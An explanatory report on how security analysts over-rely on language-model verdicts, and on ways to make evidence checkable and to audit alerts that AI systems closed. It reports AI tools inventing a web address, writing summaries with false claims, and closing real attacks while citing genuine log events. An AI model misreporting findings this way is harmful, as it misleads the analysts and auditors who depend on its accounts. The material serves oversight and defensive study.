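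Cautious wording would be most useful if it varied with the tool's actual reliability. A tool that hedged every recommendation might make analysts check more often, but they would still not know which verdicts to check.

### What practitioners worry about

Over-reliance was the greatest concern in almost all of the interviews with SOC practitioners reported in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026). The 25 participants came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. The researchers asked them to rate five risks: over-reliance, hallucination (false or invented output), bias, data leaks and declining model performance over time. Participants rated over-reliance above hallucination mainly because they feared it would lead to missed attacks.

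The two risks are connected because a model's false statement does most of its damage when somebody believes it. One engineer said over-reliance would not matter if the models never made mistakes. Participants also doubted that everyone could spot those mistakes. Some thought only experts could do so reliably, although junior analysts are often expected to benefit most from the tools.

Participants blamed over-reliance mostly on human factors, including time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a system contributes to the decision. They also mentioned that models can produce coherent explanations for wrong answers. Many wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources so they could check its verdict, but one engineer warned that the reasoning can be persuasive even when the verdict is wrong, and an analyst said the citations are not always reliable.

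A SOC manager described how people might gradually stop checking a model's output. They find that the tool works, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more until the model is making decisions that nobody consciously handed over. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Most still described human review as a safeguard, which is a reason to measure how often reviews happen instead of assuming that they do.

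These interviews record practitioners' beliefs and don't measure how often they accept wrong verdicts. Thurner and colleagues chose the five risks and described each one to the participants, which may have made over-reliance seem more prominent. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and may have been more interested in language models than their colleagues.

A majority wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense only if people reliably catch the false alarms, and the Aware group in Microsoft's trial accepted 54% of the false "malicious" verdicts. More false alarms would also add to queues already full of them. Liu and Gao, summarizing earlier research, note that frequent false alarms often lead people to stop relying on an automated aid.

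## What makes evidence quick to verify

How often reviewers check a tool's output depends partly on how long a check takes. Checks take time, and if the tool is usually right, most find nothing wrong, so reviewers who skip one are not always being careless.

### When a check is worth making

A reviewer should check a finding if:

cost of checking < chance that the finding is wrong × loss if nobody notices the error

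Suppose a finding has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an unnoticed error would cost $100. Skipping the check then costs $2 on average. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, spending 30 seconds to open a linked log entry costs $0.50 and is worthwhile, but spending ten minutes to repeat the whole investigation costs $10 and is not.

Higher stakes can justify a ten-minute check even when the finding is no more likely to be wrong. If the finding is the only reason for closing an alert, and a missed intrusion would cost $50,000, skipping the check costs $1,000 on average.

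The rule holds only if the check would expose the error. If the check would expose only one error in ten, its benefit is a tenth as large. A phisher can copy a newsletter's branding, so confirming the branding is hardly worth a few seconds.

Reviewers also have to guess how likely an error is. Every check takes them effort, but the company bears most of the loss from a missed attack, so a check that is worthwhile for the company may not seem so to a tired reviewer.

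### Experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh pros and cons in this way, in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

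The drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. Checking whether the route crossed a wall was much easier than solving a maze of that size.

Another group received the same route in words, such as "left, up, right". These participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who received no explanation. The words contained the same information as the line, but participants had to trace each step on the maze.

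In another experiment, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions may not be zero. A system that could reliably mark its own errors could also withhold the wrong suggestions.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them $0.50 rather than $0.01. In the last experiment, participants gave up more pay for a drawn route than for a written one, and more in a medium maze than in an easy one.

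These results may explain why some experiments on explanations had disappointing results. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in the study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, reading an explanation of a law school admission question took about as much effort as answering the question. Such an explanation gives people little reason to check the answer instead of accepting it.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because a person can tell whether a route is correct by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Security findings, such as the size of the laptop's transfer, rarely show so conclusively whether a verdict is right.

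### Screenshots in a university SOC

Evidence from real alerts comes from a university SOC where two researchers worked as analysts for 14 months. During that time, Banstola and colleagues built an assistant called the Companion, which uses a language model to run the lookups that analysts otherwise do by hand and to draft the report that closes the ticket. It can read from the SOC's systems but cannot change anything in them.

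Experienced analysts could use the Companion during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets.

The first version described its lookup results in text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The analysts were used to attaching screenshots from each source to their reports, so the researchers added software that opened the page behind each lookup and captured it.

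A reviewer has good reason to treat a model's written claims differently from captured pictures. A language model can write "this service flagged the address" whether or not the service did. The Companion's model could produce only text, and separate software captured the pictures, so the model could not have invented them. An analyst could confirm the result by looking at the picture, then attach the picture to the ticket.

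Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets after the change. The median similarity between draft and final report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch would score about 50%, because it describes the same incident. The Companion's share of the SOC's tickets rose from almost nothing to 47.9% in the last four weeks.

Only three tickets came before the change, so the "before" figure means very little. Use was voluntary, and analysts may have chosen tickets they expected the Companion to handle well. The researchers also revised the report's layout in July, and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the model. Drafts written with the analysts' own instructions had a median similarity of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% for those written with the original ones. The screenshots probably helped, since analysts had asked for them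 and kept using them, but their effect cannot be separated from that of these other factors.

### Using the findings and rejecting the verdict

Analysts were much readier to use what the Companion had found than to accept its conclusion:

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Content, in whole or in part | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| Recommended action | 74 of 108 (69%) |

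Many of the disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. This looks suspicious in a log, but students at the university often run such services on their own devices. The analysts knew that, but the Companion had no tool that provided this information.

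These figures measure adoption, and the study had no independent record of which verdicts were correct. An analyst who kept a draft may have checked it carefully or merely found it convenient. The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but their acceptance means the study has no example of a person using the evidence to catch an attack the Companion missed. Missed attacks were the most damaging error in Microsoft's phishing trial.

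In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the text distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from. Requiring a screenshot or log entry for every address would have exposed the error.

The same rule would not have caught the other mistake. An alert included a link to a page about a piece of malware, as background on the detection rule. The Companion looked up that malware and reported it as if it were on the computer, although nothing connected the two. A picture of the lookup would have been genuine, but the reviewer needed to ask whether the malware had anything to do with this machine.

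The Companion appears to have saved time. The two busiest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They estimated that tickets took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The third user took 20.6 minutes, within their estimate for complex tickets but well above their 8-minute estimate for routine ones. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%, but that figure relies on analysts' memories of working without the tool.

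### What it takes to check each form of evidence

The same finding can be quick or slow to check depending on how a system presents it:

| Form of evidence | What the reviewer does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Repeats the search behind each claim | The model may have invented or misread the result |
| Quoted log line | Finds the line in the log by its time or identifier | The line may be irrelevant, or the lines around it may change its meaning |
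| Query that the reviewer can rerun | Reads the search terms and runs the search | The search may cover the wrong account, period or log |
| Screenshot captured by software from the source | Reads the address and date in the picture | The lookup may concern the wrong thing |
| Test that reproduces a flaw | Runs the test in isolation and reads what it does | The test may depend on conditions that no attacker could create |

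The best form of evidence depends on the claim. A quoted log line is enough to support "the laptop sent 6 gigabytes at 02:14". The claim "no other machine has contacted this address in 90 days" is about the whole log, so no single line can support it, but a query can if the reviewer confirms that it covers all the machines and the full 90 days. Reading a query takes some skill, so a junior analyst may need a plain description next to it.

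A screenshot is useful for recording results from outside services, since those results can change. If a reputation service revises its rating next week, rerunning the lookup will not show what the analyst saw. But a reviewer cannot search a screenshot or widen its time window, so it makes sense to keep the query as well.

Layout can save time too. In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues rewrote the output of CodeQL, the code scanner that GitHub's pipeline also uses. For one flaw, CodeQL's message was only "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd." The new report explained what and where the problem was, why it mattered and how an attacker could use it. It also quoted the relevant lines of code and suggested a repair. In a study, 25 developers took 67% as long with such reports as with those from CodeQL and Amazon Q, and a larger share of their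 repairs were correct.

Some of the saving may come from the suggested repair, and repairing a flaw is a different task from deciding whether it is real. Readers also have more to verify in the new reports, because a language model, GPT-4o, wrote the explanations. Mamede and colleagues use software to check that each section contains the required kinds of information, such as a location and a severity, but a report could pass that check and still be false.

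### Proving a flaw by exploiting it

For some flaws in code, a system can provide a demonstration instead of an argument. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) describes LLMVD.js, which examines JavaScript packages from the public library npm. It looks for four types of flaw that let outside input do something harmful, such as run a command on the computer.

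LLMVD.js uses a separate language-model agent for each of four stages. The first lists suspicious places in the code, and the second discards those that an outsider probably could not exploit. The third works out what input an attack would need. The fourth writes and runs an exploit, a program that carries out the attack.

Ordinary software then checks for a specific effect, so nobody has to rely on the model's output to know whether the attack worked. Path traversal flaws let an outsider read files that should be off limits. To pass the test, an exploit for this type of flaw must print the contents of a file that the researchers prepared. For code injection, where an outsider's input runs as part of the program, the exploit must trigger a marker function.

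The researchers also inspected every exploit that passed:

| Packages | Number tested | Passed the automatic test | Accepted after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws from public collections | 517 | 490 | 433 |
| Vulnerable packages from a private collection | 259 | 256 | 244 |
| Recent packages that a text search had flagged | 260 | 84 | 36 |

On the known flaws, the best of three conventional tools produced working exploits for 223 packages, and it had to be given the file to examine. LLMVD.js cost about nine cents per package on average.

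The last row is the closest to a reviewer's situation, because nobody knew in advance which packages were vulnerable. In that row, more than half of the exploits that passed the automatic test failed inspection. Ni and colleagues applied strict criteria and think some of the rejected cases may be real flaws. Even so, a reviewer who accepted every exploit that passed the test would have accepted many that did not demonstrate a realistic attack.

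Of the 69 rejected exploits from the first two rows, 34 failed because they passed the package one of JavaScript's built-in objects, which an outside attacker normally cannot do. Another 20 imitated a missing part of the system, for example by redefining a built-in function, and so introduced the weakness themselves. Eleven used internal code or test files instead of the functions the package offers other programs. The remaining four assumed particular files or settings, or needed an outside tool such as a browser.

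A reviewer can look for these problems by reading the exploit, which should usually be quicker than reading the package. Software could catch some of them first, such as an exploit that redefines a built-in function. The demonstration narrows the reviewer's judgement to whether a real attacker could do the same.

A failed exploit attempt proves much less than a successful one. LLMVD.js found eight suspected flaws in one version of the popular package lodash and exploited the package. The researchers then renamed the variables and removed the comments, which left the package just as vulnerable, but LLMVD.js used up its allowance of steps searching about 1,046 files and found nothing. "No exploit found" is therefore weak evidence for a "benign" verdict, and a reviewer who sees it should at least ask which files the system read.

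Reviewers cannot prove most alerts about people and networks this way. An exploit shows that someone could abuse a program, but not whether anyone has. Repeating the laptop's transfer would show only that data can leave the company. The reviewer would still need records to decide whether the original transfer was theft.

### Showing evidence without recommending a verdict

Showing people less information can also make checking quicker. *ContextBuddy* describes an assistant that learns from earlier investigations which kinds of information, such as packet counts or timing, help with which alerts. It then selects what to show for each new alert. It uses SHAP contributions to present evidence for and against each possible class, such as harmless traffic, password guessing or hidden cryptocurrency mining, but does not recommend a verdict.

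Thirteen people tried it, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts with all the features on display, four with only the selected features, and four with the freedom to switch between the two:

| Display | Correct answers | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Selected features | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| Participant's choice | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

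With the selection, participants got 45 of 52 answers right instead of 34, a gain of 21.1 percentage points, and took 24% less time. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, harmless traffic that the underlying classifier had mistaken for an attack. No participant got this kind right when looking at all the features.

This experiment supports showing fewer features more than it supports withholding the verdict. The display with all the features apparently included explanations too, since participants rated their trust in the explanations. No group received a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether evidence for and against each class works better than a verdict with reasons.

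The study also gives little support to letting people ask for more information. Accuracy fell back to 65.4% when participants could switch between displays. That condition always came last, so they may have been tired, and several were unsure what to do when the two displays pointed to different answers. Experienced analysts might use the extra information better. They would also have more reason to want it, because a selection based on past investigations could leave out the detail they need to spot a new attack.

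### Deciding before seeing the verdict

A system can also withhold its verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with reasons and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

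Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call the last three designs "cognitive forcing" because they push people to think for themselves, and they reported the results for all three together. The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient:

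| Design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The forcing designs helped, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

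The forcing designs also had drawbacks. Overall, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. By these averages, their accuracy in those cases fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking tended to gain more from them, which suggests that the reviewers most inclined to skip checks might benefit least.

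In the more recent used-car study by Matschak and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, but they still switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so deciding first may have prevented some harmful switches, but it did not eliminate them. *ContextBuddy* also cites research suggesting that delayed advice can make people, particularly experienced analysts, trust a system too little.

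In a SOC, the main drawback would be the extra time, because analysts who reach a verdict alone must do the investigation the system was supposed to spare them. Under the rule for when to check, this is worthwhile only if a missed attack would be very damaging or the system is often wrong. A SOC could reserve the practice for alerts on its most important machines.

A less demanding version would show the findings and their sources immediately and hide only the verdict until the analyst had entered their own. The university analysts did something similar by choice when they kept the Companion's evidence and wrote their own conclusions. Analysts would still need to ask what the system had not looked up, because hiding the verdict would not protect them from a misleading selection of findings.

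## How auditors check alerts that have already been closed

Usually nobody looks at an alert again after an analyst or a program closes it as benign. People tend to notice when harmless activity is marked malicious, because an employee who cannot log in will complain. If an attack is marked benign, nobody complains unless it later does visible damage, and an attacker who only copies files may do none. When software closes alerts automatically, as Microsoft's phishing agent does, the auditor may be the first person to see them.

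The *Monetary Penalty Notice* from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes an intrusion that the British construction group Interserve overlooked in 2020. On 1 April an employee opened a phishing email that installed malware. The company's security software removed some of the files and reported success, and nobody checked whether anything was left. The attacker still had access, broke into a server two days later, and took over 283 systems and 16 accounts on 1 and 2 May. According to the ICO's *biggest cyber risk is complacency not hackers* (2022), a thorough investigation of the first alert would have revealed that the attacker still had access. An auditor who reopened the alert in early April would have had several weeks to prevent the worst of the damage.

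Many organisations learn of an intrusion from someone else. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, found that victims discovered the first evidence themselves in 52% of its cases, outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers did so in 14%. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when they were detected, or 122 days in espionage cases. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has noticed yet.

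### What language models closed in a simulation

Researchers can count missed attacks in a simulation because they know where every attack is. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses an invented company with 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 types of log, modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. In one test, earlier stages of the pipeline combined weak signals into 114 alerts over a day and a half, and a language model then decided which alerts to close. For 59 of the 114 alerts, the model's input included part of an attack that counted towards the results.

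| Setup | False alarms left per day | Attack alerts closed (of 59) | Detected attacks left with no alert (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |

Without limits, the models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed them an attack. The number of lost attacks, in the last column, is lower because one attack can raise several alerts, and analysts can still find it if one of them stays open. An auditor should count both wrong closures and lost attacks, since a SOC may lose few attacks only because a second alert happened to stay open.

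Every event the models cited was in the data they received, so an auditor who checked only the citations would have found nothing wrong with any of the closures.

The study's recommended configuration leaves fewer decisions to the model. The earlier stages give each alert a risk score, and fixed rules send every alert with a score of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst. Certain rare and severe signals also bypass the model. The model can close other alerts only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9.

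In three simulated two-day periods, the earlier stages detected 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of those to people regardless of the model's verdict, so only the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

Even if none of 25 attacks were lost, the true loss rate could be up to about 11%. In three new periods, Gemini 4 lost four attacks. The rules also depend on the earlier stages identifying what is risky. The whole pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the types its detection rules were tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. Many of the attacks it missed never reached the model, so auditing the alerts the model closed would not find them.

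Roughly a third of the alerts that the models closed in the first test were attacks, so an auditor who reopened ten at random would very probably have found one. But the simulation contained about 49 attacks a day for a company of 200 people. In a real SOC, missed attacks are a much smaller share of closed alerts, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from reopening ten.

### How much a random sample can show

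Suppose that 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is an attack, and an auditor reopens *n* of them at random:

chance that the sample contains an attack = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 300 alerts the chance is only 26%. The other 74% of the time, the auditor finds nothing, however careful they are.

If *p* is the true share of attacks among closed alerts, a sample of *n* alerts contains no attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Finding no attacks in 300 alerts therefore supports a rate below about 1%, but not a rate of zero. In a SOC that closed 100,000 alerts, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 missed attacks.

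| Alerts reopened | Chance of including an attack, if 1 in 1,000 is one | Upper limit on the rate if none turns up | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 1% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 500 hours |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to an audit, because rereading 300 tickets is much less thorough than searching the logs behind them.

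The consulting firm PwC says the usual sample is about 10% of closed tickets, in an advertisement for an AI agent that reviews all of them. On average, a 10% sample leaves out nine in ten of the attacks that analysts missed. Reviewing every ticket would avoid that and could also reveal patterns, such as a procedure that analysts often skip. But PwC's agent scores tickets against procedures and industry frameworks, and an analyst can follow every procedure and still miss an attack. PwC doesn't report how many missed attacks the agent has found.

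### Choosing the riskiest closures

Auditors can find more attacks in the same time by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. One warning sign is that an alert was closed after searches that found nothing. In the five simpler setups that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the models closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. Their published rates imply that about 9% of the other closures were attacks. A real SOC should expect much lower figures, because 18% of the test alerts came from attacks.

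Sampling only the closures where no search returned anything would be a mistake. The five setups missed attacks 602 times, and in 391 of those cases at least one search had returned something.

Suppose a SOC has closed 100,000 alerts, including 100 attacks, and that half of the attacks are among 10,000 closures with a warning sign. If the auditor takes 200 alerts from that group and 100 from the rest, the chance of including an attack rises from 26% to 65%. The auditor must then weight the results to estimate the total:

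estimated missed attacks = sum over groups of (attacks found × alerts in the group ÷ alerts sampled)

One attack among the 200 risky alerts suggests about 50 missed attacks in that group, with a wide margin of error. Treating all 300 alerts as a single random sample would give an estimate of 333 missed attacks for the whole SOC, which is far too high.

*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes a system of this kind at InfoGuard, a security company that runs a SOC for its customers. Software groups cases by sensor and severity, then draws a random sample every week, with a higher quota for critical cases. Because selection is automatic, no one can steer the audit away from their own cases. Reviewers work through a mandatory checklist.

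Bortoluzzi also proposes adapting ISO 2859-1, an industrial standard for inspecting batches of goods. A SOC would set a maximum error rate for each class of mistake, and would inspect more after bad results and less after a run of good ones. This suits common faults, such as a ticket with no clear justification. It is riskier for missed attacks. In the example of 1 attack per 1,000 closures, three random samples of 300 would contain no attacks 41% of the time. The SOC might then reduce its checks even though the system had not improved. Bortoluzzi gives no results from InfoGuard's audits.

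Severity is also an imperfect guide to risk. Mandiant warns that some groups specialise in small break-ins that look like routine malware, then pass the access to a more dangerous group. The median time before the second group had access was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. A weekly audit cannot stop an attack that moves this fast, but it can show whether a SOC is closing such alerts too readily. An auditor should therefore include some low-severity alerts in the sample.

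### Reviewing without seeing the verdict

An auditor who sees the original verdict may simply agree with it, as analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often did. An auditor's own misses weaken a clean sample:

upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ (alerts reviewed × share of attacks the auditor recognises)

Those analysts missed 17% of attacks without the verdict and 46% with it. If auditors missed attacks at the same rates, finding none in a sample of 300 closed alerts would support an upper limit on the share that were attacks of about 1.2% without the verdict and 1.9% with it.

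In a blind second review, the reviewer receives the alert and access to the logs, but not the first analyst's verdict, rationale or notes. The audit queue should also include some escalated alerts, because otherwise the reviewer will know that every alert in it was closed as benign. After the reviewer records a verdict and reasons, someone compares them with the first analyst's, and a third person settles any disagreement.

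Those disagreements can take up much of the auditor's time. Unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial called 35% of the benign emails malicious. At that rate, 300 blind reviews would produce about 105 disagreements, nearly all of them false alarms. Reviewers who can query live systems may do better than people judging screenshots, but a disagreement still only justifies rechecking the alert.

### Planting known attacks

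An auditor can also stage harmless attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the system closes. This estimates the system's miss rate, which is the share of attacks it closes, whereas a random sample of closed alerts estimates what share of them are attacks. If the system closes 5 of 50 staged attacks, its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. If 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is a real attack, an auditor would need to sample about 50,000 closed alerts to find 50 real attacks.

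The test attacks must enter at the start of the pipeline, look like ordinary activity and be unknown to the analysts on duty. Someone with a list of them also has to be available, so that nobody disconnects a real server in response to a test.

Planted attacks can make a SOC overconfident if they resemble the ones it already knows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* proposes running simulated attacks every night, and its main measures stayed close to their reference values in a new simulated period. But in the same study, detection fell from 88% to 17% on unfamiliar types of attack. Someone other than the people who tune the detection rules should therefore help design the tests.

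The same method can test auditors. If a manager puts 20 tickets with known wrong verdicts into the audit queue and the auditor catches 15, the auditor recognises roughly 75% of such mistakes. That figure can go into the formula for the upper limit.

### What the record must keep

When an audit finds a wrong verdict, the auditor has to work out how it happened, sometimes months later. That takes more than the final report:

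| What to keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The alert and other inputs, as the system received them | Device lists and user accounts may have changed since |
| Every query, with its accounts and time window | To see what the system never searched |
| The raw responses, including errors and empty results | An outside service may have changed its rating, and a failed search differs from an empty one |
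| The versions of the model and prompt, and the settings | To find other verdicts that may have the same fault |
| Each finding and the records it cites | To identify the first false or irrelevant claim |
| The uncertainty that the system stated | To learn whether the analyst had a warning |
| Every human change, with the name, time and reason | To separate the system's mistakes from the analyst's |

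The information in the last two rows is easily lost. At the university Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts deleted statements of uncertainty from 26 of 108 draft reports. They may have had good reasons, such as having resolved the doubt themselves, but an auditor who sees only the final report cannot tell.

Running the model again does not replace a record of its original response. In the simulation, Gemini 4 did not always repeat its answers, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The logs may also be gone by the time of the audit. Mandiant found that intruders using a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM stayed in victims' systems for an average of 393 days, while many organisations delete logs after 90 days. Some intruders also erase logs on machines they control, so Mandiant advises sending copies to central storage immediately.

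dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA-Security*, proposes a design for keeping such a record. The system audits software repositories, not alerts, but much of the design would transfer. It divides an audit into 26 tasks with 95 checks. An AI agent must claim a task before working on it and then submit its findings in a fixed format, with a severity, an explanation and the code or settings that serve as evidence. Ordinary software rejects any submission that breaks the rules and adds the rest to a log that nobody can overwrite. An agent cannot quietly reopen a finished task, so corrections appear as separate entries.

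The system builds the final report from this log. To check the report, software replays the log from the beginning and compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. A SOC could use the same method to show that nobody had altered a ticket after an incident.

Replay proves only that the report matches the log, so it will also reproduce any false finding the system accepted. Dos Santos Filho acknowledges that poor checks can produce a well-documented but weak audit. The paper describes a plan to test the design against simpler AI reviews on at least two repositories, but reports no results.

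### What incident summaries leave out

Many people who rely on a verdict never open the full record. Managers, lawyers and auditors often start with a short summary, and a mistake in it can hide what the record shows. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied such summaries in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, with 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including malware, phishing, exposed passwords and keys, and break-ins to cloud servers.

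Gemini 1.5 Flash received each ticket without its final summary and wrote a new one. Fifteen of the analysts then read the tickets and made 211 comparisons of the two summaries without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 61% of comparisons. They found factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and in the human summary in 4%. They also found details missing from the AI summary in 35%.

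Some of the mistakes would have misled an auditor. One AI summary left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using an exposed key. Another implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run. A third included a claim, found nowhere in the ticket, that a project's owner was improving security. Tickets also contain early theories that analysts later reject, so a model can repeat something from the ticket that is wrong.

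The instructions probably caused some of the omissions, because they called for two or three sentences without technical words or dates, which leaves little room for the details an auditor needs. The human summaries had gaps too, and analysts judged that the AI version had better coverage in 41% of comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

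Analysts improved the AI's draft summaries by editing them, correcting at least one factual error in 59% of 75 drafts. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited ones in 77% of 150 comparisons. However, the people who wrote the originals were handling live incidents and may have had less time. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts could let errors through, and suggest regularly reviewing a sample of summaries written with and without AI.

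One analyst valued writing summaries from scratch because it let them check that the investigation had answered its original questions. A SOC that automates the summary may lose that check, and an auditor would not be able to tell from a fluent summary that the check had been skipped.

### Decisions that are easy to defend

Audits also influence the decisions they examine. The 12 security professionals whom Singh and Mulgund interviewed for their 2025 study wanted to be able to defend their overrides of the AI. They had regulators, lawyers and internal auditors in mind, according to *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a University at Buffalo article about Singh's research. The article also describes organisations that require a second opinion, two approvals or a written reason when someone disagrees with the AI.

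The decision that is easiest to defend is not always the most accurate. An analyst who fears blame for a missed attack can escalate a doubtful alert and leave a colleague to resolve it. If the SOC requires a written reason only for overriding the AI, accepting a poorly supported "benign" verdict takes less effort and exposes the analyst to less criticism. Both are plausible consequences of what the interviewees described, but the interviews do not measure how often either happens.

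Auditors can reduce this pressure by requiring analysts to name the record that supports the harmless explanation when they accept a "benign" verdict, and the evidence against the verdict when they reject it. Auditors should also sample accepted and overridden verdicts separately and check both against the logs, since a well-written reason for an override can be as wrong as the AI's rationale.
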